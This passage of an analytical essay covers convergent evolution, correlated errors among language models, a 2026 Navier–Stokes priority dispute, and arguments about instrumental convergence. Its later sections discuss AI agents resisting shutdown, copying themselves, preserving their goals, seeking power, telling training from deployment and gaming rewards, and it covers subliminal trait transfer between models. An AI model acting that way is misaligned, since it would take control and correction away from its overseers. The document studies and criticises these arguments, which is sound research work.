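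Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, along with comparisons of wild species. They conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been separated, though they call the laboratory support for this tentative. If they are right, convergence is most common among close relatives, where it is the weakest evidence that a design is necessary because the lineages share most of their machinery.

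Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, examined ten populations of fish that had separately colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a poison that kills most animals. Their lineages span more than 40 million years of evolution. For each of the 45 possible pairs of populations, the researchers counted how many of 11,390 genes had become more or less active in both. Pairs shared more of these changes when their springs had similar water and climate, but not when they were more closely related.

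This result comes from one tissue, the gills, in one family of fish, so it is weak evidence against the broader trend. But it suggests that not every difference between lineages is an accident of history, because lineages that seem to have solved the same problem differently may have faced slightly different problems.

### Different designs for the same job

Woodpeckers find grubs inside dead wood, chisel down to them with a hammering beak and pull them out with a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, does the same job with chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger. Blount and colleagues explain the difference by ancestry, since primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. The aye-aye shows that extracting grubs does not require a beak, though a biologist who had seen only birds might have concluded that it does.

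Many other jobs can be done with several designs. Losos mentions that some burrowing rodents dig with their forelegs, some with their hind legs and some with their teeth. Fish of the wrasse family produce the same suction with many different jaw structures. In such cases, animals may converge in what they can do but not in how their bodies do it. Anyone claiming necessity then has to specify whether they mean the ability or the structure behind it.

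Lists like McGhee's don't include these failures to converge. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times within the order Carnivora, and once each in two other groups of mammals. Blount and colleagues ask how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them, which we rarely know. Only the predators that thrived without sabre teeth would be evidence against a claim that sabre teeth were necessary.

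Blount and colleagues also point out that it is just as easy to list designs that evolved only once, such as the elephant, the platypus and the chameleon. They offer New Zealand as a counterexample to the expectation that life on other planets would resemble ours. It had no native land mammals except bats, and it ended up with kiwis, moas, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that forages partly on the ground. This is good evidence that similar environments need not produce similar animals when the starting stock is different, but weaker evidence about what would happen with the same stock, or on a continent, where more lineages compete.

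We can't infer that a trait is contingent just because it evolved once, either, as Powell and Mariscal caution. The first lineage to evolve a useful design may spread so quickly that it leaves no room for another to do so. The design might then evolve exactly once in every replay of evolution.

### When convergence is not adaptation

Losos explains that the way organisms develop can also make lineages converge. Selection can only act on the variants that arise, and if an organism's development makes some variants much easier to produce than others, lineages will tend to end up with those. Convergence therefore need not mean that natural selection favours the same design in each lineage, although we have mostly assumed so far that it does.

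The number of toes on a salamander's foot depends partly on the number of cells in the limb bud, the small lump of tissue from which the leg grows. When a species evolves a smaller body or larger cells, the bud contains fewer cells, and the foot often develops four toes instead of five. Many species have lost a toe in this way. Selection may only have favoured a smaller body, so the repeated loss doesn't show that four toes are better for walking.

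Some limits on variation probably apply much more widely than those set by a salamander's limb bud. Powell and Mariscal describe the hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA molecule that cuts itself and has evolved many times. It may have evolved so often because many different RNA sequences fold into its shape. If so, we should expect it wherever life uses RNA. A limit on variation can therefore make a design likely across many histories or only within one family of animals. Finding that the same gene changed each time doesn't show which of these is true, or that the design is second-best. Losos recommends direct tests, such as breeding animals for the missing form or engineering alternatives and measuring how well they work.

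Chance produces convergence too. DNA has only four letters, so if two lineages have the same letter at some position and each replaces it once, they will end up with the same new letter a third of the time, assuming all replacements are equally likely. A biologist comparing millions of positions is bound to find many such matches.

We need a null model, a calculation or simulation of how much lineages would resemble each other by chance alone. In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton built one for body shape by generating family trees on a computer and letting each measurement drift up or down at random along the branches. Stayton then counted how often distant branches ended up alike and compared the result with real measurements of lizard skulls, including those of plant-eating lizards that biologists regarded as a case of convergence. The simulated trees contained just as much convergence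 as the real one.

The amount of resemblance among the plant-eating lizards therefore can't establish whether they resemble one another by chance. Random resemblance would not usually correlate with diet or habitat, so Losos argues that we should check whether lineages that share a trait also share an environment. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* also notes that measuring more traits tends to reveal more matches.

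Counts of genetic convergence can mislead without a proper comparison. Bats and toothed whales both find their way by echolocation, and one search of mammal genomes reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places. According to Allard and Kumar's *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, other researchers applied the same method to groups of species with no trait in common, such as cows and echolocating bats, and found about as much convergence. The figure of 200 therefore mostly reflected background convergence unrelated to echolocation. The evidence for a few individual hearing genes is better because it includes experiments on those genes.

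*What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) applies this lesson to the whole debate, arguing that without null models, even a very long list of examples does not show that convergence is common, let alone that limits on evolution caused it. This is a serious objection to the catalogues of Conway Morris and McGhee, but a much weaker one against complex matches like the camera eye, because random drift is very unlikely to assemble a lens, a retina and the nerves that serve them in several lineages.

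### How alignment writers use these ideas

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, have borrowed from both sides of this debate. Some hope to use convergent evolution to predict what advanced AI will be like. They imagine alien scientists who know nothing of our physics but have models of sharks and dolphins and some of their evolutionary history. The aliens might infer much about how water resists a moving object from the body shape the animals share. Similarly, if many lineages evolved intelligence or goal-directed behaviour, we might discover pressures that would also act on AI systems.

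The same writers warn that every known case of convergence in biology depends on some earlier condition. This matters for AI because alignment researchers often assume that certain dangerous traits, such as seeking power, are convergent, meaning that they would arise however AI development went. Sharks and dolphins share a shape partly because both have a backbone, and large invertebrate predators such as lobsters and octopuses look nothing like them. Trees evolved many times, but only among plants with internal tissue for carrying water, and that tissue seems to have evolved just once, more than 400 million years ago. A trait can therefore be almost inevitable once some condition holds, even if the condition itself might never have arisen.

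This is close to Powell and Mariscal's idea of scope. It also gives researchers a practical approach, which is to ask what a dangerous trait depends on and try to prevent that, instead of trying to catch every system that develops the trait. For example, situational awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise facts about itself and tell whether it is in training or in real use. One guess is that it develops readily only in systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Whether that is true may depend on how strictly we define situational awareness, just as the ancestry of "trees" depends on whether we include tree ferns.

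Convergence among animals is also weak evidence about AI. The animals that evolved intelligence all had to survive and reproduce, and they share many genes and cell types. We may learn from their convergence what happens to living things under those conditions, but an AI system need not meet any of them.

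## How can one tell whether two arrivals were independent?

Biologists can often trace genes and family trees to check whether two lineages evolved a trait separately. Customs, inventions and computer programs have no genes, so we need other ways to detect inheritance and copying.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and found that some customs went together more often than chance would explain. For example, husbands were more likely to avoid their wives' parents in societies where couples lived with the wife's family. Tylor thought the living arrangement led to the avoidance. Francis Galton, a statistician who heard Tylor present this work, asked how many of the societies were independent. If twenty societies had inherited both customs from one ancestral people, the customs had come together only once. Societies can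 also lose independence by borrowing customs from their neighbours.

Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. The simplest remedy is to count fewer societies. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures, and Murdock and Douglas White then picked about one from each, 186 in all. This removes the most obvious duplicates but discards most of the data, and societies in different groups may still have traded or shared a distant ancestor.

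### Comparing differences instead of species

Species pose the same problem. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that biologists who treat related species as independent data points overstate the significance of their results. His solution, independent contrasts, is to compare the differences between relatives. Two species change separately after they split, so the difference between them reflects only what has happened since then.

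*Independent Contrasts* (Lewis 2024) gives a small example with two measurements, X and Y, for four species. Species A, B, C and D have X values of 28, 32, 19 and 17 and Y values of −96, −92, 140 and 146. Species with a high X have a low Y, and the correlation is −0.97. If the species were independent, a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

Suppose that A and B split a million years ago, as did C and D, but that the two pairs split from each other ten million years ago. We take one difference within each pair and one between the averages of the pairs. If traits drift at random, the typical difference grows with the square root of the time since the split, so we divide each difference by that square root.

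A and B have each evolved separately for a million years, for a total of 2 million. The ancestors of the two pairs each evolved separately for nine million years, and we add half a million to each because the average of two living species is only an estimate of their ancestor, for a total of 19 million.

| Comparison | Difference in X | Difference in Y | Divide by | Scaled X | Scaled Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
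| A minus B | −4 | −4 | √2 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| C minus D | 2 | −6 | √2 | 1.4 | −4.2 |
| Average of A and B minus average of C and D | 12 | −237 | √19 | 2.8 | −54.4 |

The correlation between the scaled differences is −0.65, but with only three comparisons, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 35% of the time. The original pattern came almost entirely from one ancient split. Since then, X and Y have changed in the same direction in one pair and in opposite directions in the other.

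The method's reliability depends on the accuracy of the family tree and the assumption of random drift. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) warn in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* that a single large jump deep in the tree can make two traits look related even after the correction. The method accounts for inheritance but not borrowing, which is a serious limitation for customs and technology.

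### What shared mistakes reveal

In 1827 the mathematician Charles Babbage reported that six errors in a Dutch table of logarithms from 1628 also appeared in many later tables, including one printed in China. The shared errors were very strong evidence of copying. Even if two people made mistakes in the same six places, and each wrong digit was equally likely to be any of nine, they would write the same six wrong digits only about once in 530,000 tries. The thousands of correct entries were no evidence of copying, because anyone who calculates a logarithm correctly gets the same digits.

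Editors of old texts use the same reasoning to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Suppose an author wrote "the king crossed the river at dawn". Two manuscripts that both have this sentence may descend from the original separately. If both have "liver" instead of "river", probably one scribe copied the other's manuscript, or both copied a lost manuscript that already had the mistake.

Paul Maas's handbook *Textual Criticism* tells editors to treat a shared mistake as evidence of copying only if two scribes would be very unlikely to make it separately. For example, when a phrase occurs twice on a page, scribes easily skip from the first occurrence to the second and leave out everything in between, so two manuscripts can share a gap like this without any copying.

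Shared details that work well can also reveal copying if they are arbitrary, like the owls over the builders' doors or the file and event names that some coding agents have in common.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random choices among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between accurate models, even those from different companies.

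*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among fifteen models that answered questions about Colombian law. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the fifteen was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If the models had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

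Models that agree on wrong answers don't always share a source. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, just as two scribes copying a text may independently skip the same line. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that better models may prefer some wrong answers because they are closer to the truth. Giving the same questions to people would help distinguish a shared source from a misleading question, since a badly worded question should mislead people too.

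But questions that tempt models in general toward the same wrong answer can't easily explain why models from the same developer agree more than others. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also found that patterns of wrong answers were distinctive enough to sort models into families, much as an editor groups manuscripts by their shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar result in forecasting. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of cases, the three models count as only about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation doesn't come from how the models were trained, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction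 when an unlikely event happens. But such events also raise the correlation between human forecasters, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

Models also agree on questions that have no wrong answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The river is a cliché that many people would choose too, so the less obvious weaver is better evidence of a shared source.

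### How models influence one another

Competing developers train their models on much of the same web text, so a design that appears in thousands of online tutorials will reach every company's models through those same tutorials.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller versions of its R1 model, which it had made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. Someone who compared an Alibaba-based version with a Meta-based one might think they were unrelated, although both had been trained on answers from R1.

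This can happen by accident too, because the web now contains a lot of text written by models. An earlier DeepSeek model sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. This is the kind of shared error that editors look for, but we can't tell whether DeepSeek deliberately trained the model on ChatGPT's answers or collected them with other web pages.

A third channel is a common base model, the general-purpose model that developers train further to make a product. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the lists, which had no visible connection with owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

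The effect usually disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. If two networks start with the same internal numbers, a small enough step of training one to imitate the other's outputs will also tend to make it more like the other in general, whatever the outputs are about.

Searching a model's training data for a design can't prove that the model didn't get the design from another model. We also have to know which base model each model started from. If the base models are unrelated, subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, but ordinary copying through readable text is still possible.

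### When several models recommend the same design

Suppose five models from five companies all recommend the same way of storing a project's data. We can apply the builders' formula, assuming a 10% chance beforehand that the design is necessary and a 30% chance that a model would recommend it if it weren't. One recommendation raises the chance that the design is necessary to 27%. Five independent recommendations would raise it to about 98%, but with a correlation of 0.77, as in the forecasting study, five raise it only to 32%.

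Advice about design may be more or less correlated than forecasts, so this is only a rough guide. As with the builders, we could estimate the correlation better by checking whether the models agree on other choices where several options work. If they do, as with the metaphors about time, their agreement about data storage is weaker evidence that the design is necessary.

The first recommendation may still be useful, since it can draw on what thousands of engineers have written, but the other four mostly draw on the same writing. A different recommendation from one model can be more useful than a fifth identical one, because it may suggest an alternative to test.

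### Simultaneous discovery in science

Scientists have long shared sources too. Ogburn and Thomas, who compiled the list of simultaneous inventions, argued that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist in a culture. Two inventors can work independently of each other and still have read the same journals and used the same instruments. Their agreement then shows what was within reach of people with those resources, but not that people without them would have had the same idea.

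The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science. Scientists often abandon work when someone else publishes first, so many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer would otherwise have had several. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

Chance could produce a similar pattern. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 184 apples would have two hands on them and 61 would have three. That ratio of 3 to 1 is close to Merton's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between discoveries made twice and discoveries made three times. But 368 apples would have no hand on them, so many multiple discoveries can occur even if no particular discovery is inevitable.

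Two scientists may discover the same fact simply because it is true, just as two correct tables of logarithms match. Comparing their methods is usually a better way to tell whether one influenced the other.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed would grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

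Shortly before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working with Buckmaster privately, had released proofs of blowup under a smooth force for three simpler sets of equations. These included the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

Buckmaster and Alpöge started from a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, the method builds the flow in stages. Each stage adds a small, rapidly varying correction that brings the flow closer to blowing up but hardly changes the force. After infinitely many stages, the flow blows up while the force stays smooth.

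Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* explains why Buckmaster was suspicious. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else trying a smooth force, and heard that OpenAI had used one only after information about the pair's progress had reached the company. The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and reports getting no answer. But Buckmaster had not yet seen OpenAI's proof, and wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

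OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It gave different groups of AI agents all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow an outside force. About 100 agents first proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, a different result from the pair's. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and maintains that the proofs differ significantly. Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different.

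OpenAI at first conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian magazine (2026), the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include 15 August, when the pair obtained their Euler result, but not most of the previous year, when they were already working on the problem. The statement also does not mention Alpöge's prompts.

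*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian mathematician, considers three possibilities. OpenAI may have used the drafts, learned only that a particular strategy was promising, or found a similar method independently. The author concludes that the public evidence is not enough to tell which happened.

That seems right, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the official versions allow a force, so using one is not very distinctive. The timing alone is not good evidence of copying either. Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that a third team had released a "completely independent" result on the Euler equations at almost the same time. That team used a neural network to find a promising candidate for blowup but had not yet proved that it works.

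However, even by OpenAI's own account, its effort was not fully independent, because the rumour prompted it. Knowing that someone has solved a famous problem helps, because it suggests that others could solve it too. Whether the rumour also revealed the method depends on exactly what OpenAI's staff heard.

The published proofs can settle only part of the question. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's papers "describe no method" for how the agents found the results. Mathematicians could still compare the proofs with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's dated drafts and look for unusual constants, unnecessary steps or mistakes that appear in both. They would have to leave out anything that also appears in the pair's published work, because the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and may have found it there.

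Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. To settle the matter, investigators would need several records, all with dates:

- what OpenAI's staff heard and wrote about the pair's work before and during the project
- every prompt they gave the agents, including the later ones that passed ideas between groups
- the agents' 2.7 million messages and a list of the pages they opened, which would show where the idea of the construction first appeared
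- the data used to train each version of the model, including any that came from either mathematician's Codex sessions

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts, but that would cover only the second item. Investigators could also restart a saved version of the model many times with only the problem statement, much as Blount and colleagues revived frozen bacteria. If the agents often found the same construction, and the saved version had not already learned from the drafts, independent discovery would be more plausible.

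Whatever the records show, a force turned out not to be necessary. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof of Navier–Stokes blowup without one in November. OpenAI had already published its own proofs, so this was not an independent arrival. But a working alternative refutes a claim of necessity even if its inventors have read everyone else's work.

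## Would agents with almost any goal seek power and self-preservation?

So far we have asked whether existing designs had to turn out the way they did. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, began as a prediction. Before any AI system was capable enough to test the idea, theorists argued that very different systems would end up with the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The prediction therefore avoids a common fault of convergence arguments, which is picking the shared features after seeing the results. But without observations, its strength depends entirely on the reasoning behind it.

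### From drives to a thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. The paper's opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off and breaks into other machines to copy itself. Nobody programmed it to do either, but being switched off would stop it from winning games.

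Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for designs without them. His phrase "of any design" sounds stronger, like the strongest grade of necessity, in which no alternative is possible.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put the idea more carefully, as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent seeks for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

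Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People with very different aims fill out tax returns, and few feel a drive to do so. They do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

Bostrom also allows exceptions. An agent might change its own final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. If someone switches off a robot that was told to fetch coffee, a second robot with the same instructions can still fetch it. Staying in operation is therefore close to necessary only for an agent whose goal nobody else will carry out.

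### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the thesis as a theorem. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action determines either the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

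Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or walk down a corridor to a library, a workshop or a garden, where it will stay for good. It is perfectly patient, so it cares only about the reward of its end state. The four end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order.

Shutdown and the three rooms can be ranked by reward in 24 orders. Shutdown ranks first in six of them, and the optimal policy is then to accept it. In the other 18, or three quarters, one of the rooms ranks first, and the agent has to stay on to reach it. With 99 rooms instead of three, staying on would be optimal for 99% of the orders.

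Counting every order is impractical in a large world, so Turner and colleagues use symmetry. If an order ranks shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the library produces an order that ranks the library best and so favours staying on. Each order that favours shutdown produces a different swapped order, so at least as many orders favour staying on as favour shutdown.

One swap guarantees only that staying on is at least as good as shutdown for half of the orders. In our example, we can also swap shutdown with the workshop or the garden. Each of the six orders that favour shutdown then has three partners that favour staying on, which gives the 18. Turner and colleagues suspect that more possible swaps usually mean a stronger tendency, but they leave that question to later work.

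Ties in reward weaken the result. Suppose three of the four end states have a reward of 1 and the last has 0. The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only if shutdown has the 0, which is true in one of the four possible arrangements. In the other three it is indifferent, because shutdown is as good as the best room.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with only one possible future has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice of two futures has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many possible goals, and it need not involve control over anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorem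 doesn't prove this.

For the 18 orders that favour staying on, the theorem supports the second grade of necessity, in which alternatives exist but perform worse. For the other six, staying on would defeat the goal. So even in this simple world, it is false that an agent must avoid shutdown whatever its goal. The theorem establishes how common it is, among all the ways of arranging the same rewards, for a goal to favour staying on.

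### Optimal agents and real ones

Real agents are rarely optimal, and they often can't observe everything that matters. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to real agents but have not proved it.

One of their own examples shows how conclusions about optimal agents could fail for agents that learn. Going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by one action among an astronomical number of useless ones. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so in practice it has more options on the left.

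Patience matters too, because the reason to stay on comes from the states beyond the corridor. If the agent in our example cared only about the next state, it would compare shutdown with the corridor, and random rewards would favour each half the time.

An optimal agent doesn't always choose the more powerful position. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between positions with power 3/4 and 2/3, in which the weaker position is the better choice two times out of three. Power measures how well an agent would do on average across goals, so an extra option can raise it even if agents with most goals wouldn't use it.

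Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Clark reports that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem in 2022 to a broad class of agents that need not be optimal. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results are closer to how developers build AI systems. But they still cover a range of possible goals, so they depend on how we count or weight those goals.

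### What counts as a different outcome?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Instead of shutting down, an agent can enter a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. If we replace shutdown in our example with nine such states, nine of the twelve end states are dreams, so three quarters of the reward orders favour entering Dreamland.

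Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. They can accept the result, but then there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, but then we learn little about what agents will do by counting states.

The second option is more plausible, and it reveals a weakness in our example. We got three quarters by counting the library, the workshop and the garden as three outcomes and shutdown as one. Defenders can answer that this division is natural, since many goals depend on what the agent does in the world and few distinguish between ways of being switched off. This is a reasonable claim about which goals are likely, but it is not something the theorem proves.

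In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also asks what we could predict about an agent with random desires. Gallow assumes the agent may care about every detail of how things go, including which choices it made along the way. Under this assumption, an agent facing a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one protects its life and the other ends it.

Gallow does find a bias when one choice leads to others. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one per day. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. It will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all nine others, so it will probably wait. The reasoning is the same as in our example with the rooms.

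But the option that leaves an agent more choices later can also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of destruction. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and only one begins by stopping. If random desires make every plan equally likely to be the favourite, the agent will probably play.

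Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the claim that agents would seek to survive. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which would leave the world roughly as it would have been without the agent. It can also choose to act, so survival makes possible nearly every outcome that destruction does, and others as well.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree because Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, while Gallow's might care whether they pulled the trigger twice or three times. Tarsney's assumption better fits an agent built to fetch coffee or prove theorems, because such goals hardly ever depend on details like that. The roulette example is therefore better evidence against drawing desires at random than against the claim that agents would seek self-preservation. But it does show that even survival is a convergent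 goal only if we assume something about what the agents want.

### Would an agent keep its goals?

Gallow's analysis gives more support to goal preservation. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Three results are possible: it keeps its desires and gets A, it keeps them and gets B, or it changes them and gets A. The agent should keep its desires if either of the first two is best, which has a probability of two-thirds if all three are equally likely to be best.

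*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that judges each option by its present desires, as Gallow's agent does, will still tend to keep those desires. For predicting behavior, that tendency matters more than whether changing goals would be irrational.

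### How much can we predict?

A real bias can still be of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Gallow points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He also proves that when an agent with randomly drawn desires makes a single choice among three acts, each act has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

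Tarsney gets stronger results by defining power in terms of the odds an agent can give to different outcomes. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent produce every set of odds that the other does, and some further ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra options let the agent improve on the other position's odds whatever it wants, any agent that chooses by expected value and prefers some outcomes to others is practically certain to choose the more powerful position.

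This is the second grade of necessity for practically every goal, since every agent with preferences would do worse in the weaker position. But most real choices don't meet the condition, because they open some possibilities and close others. A promotion might bring a bigger budget but leave no time for a quiet private life.

When neither position offers everything the other does, we may not be able to tell which is more powerful without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6.

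| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers A, and one that is hard to please prefers B. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

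The prediction improves for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, where they could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would do at least about as well from that position as from any other, and usually much better, so it might accept large sacrifices or risks to get there. If future AI systems have to live among many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict fairly little about them from instrumental convergence.

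Tarsney adds that exact probabilities may not matter much for safety, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent system would seek power would be alarming. That is true, but it supports the argument only if we have reason to think the chance is anywhere near 50%.

### How much power would an agent seek?

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
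- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in this way depends on the last claim. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Gallow adds that something can be useful and still not be worth getting. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

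Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the last claim. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do that in many ways without overthrowing anyone. Thorstad also notes that an agent can seek power in the theorem's sense in order to benefit humanity.

Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all give way to anyone with a strong preference, each of them could get any topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But this depends on their willingness to give way. When agents want different things and refuse to yield, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it.

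Gallow doubts that random desires would make an agent likely to eliminate humanity, partly because a world without people might leave the agent with fewer choices. This could be true, but it is about as speculative as the opposite view. These criticisms show that the published arguments don't establish the catastrophic claim, not that the claim is false. Tarsney makes the same observation about both critics.

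### Are trained goals like a random draw?

Developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

Thorstad illustrates this objection with someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of the values would favour a crime, but the helper would be no more likely to commit one.

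This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. Training may make some goals far more likely than others, just as development makes some kinds of feet more likely in salamanders. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer this objection, because it is only about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible.

However, goals that aren't random could favour staying on even more often than random ones. In our example, shutdown was the best outcome for a quarter of the reward orders. Hardly any developer would train a coding assistant to value being off above all else, and most useful jobs require the assistant to be running. So for real systems, it may matter more whether training also gives them a reliable reason to accept shutdown when someone asks.

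Thorstad accepts that training often goes somewhat wrong. In one experiment, an agent received rewards for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

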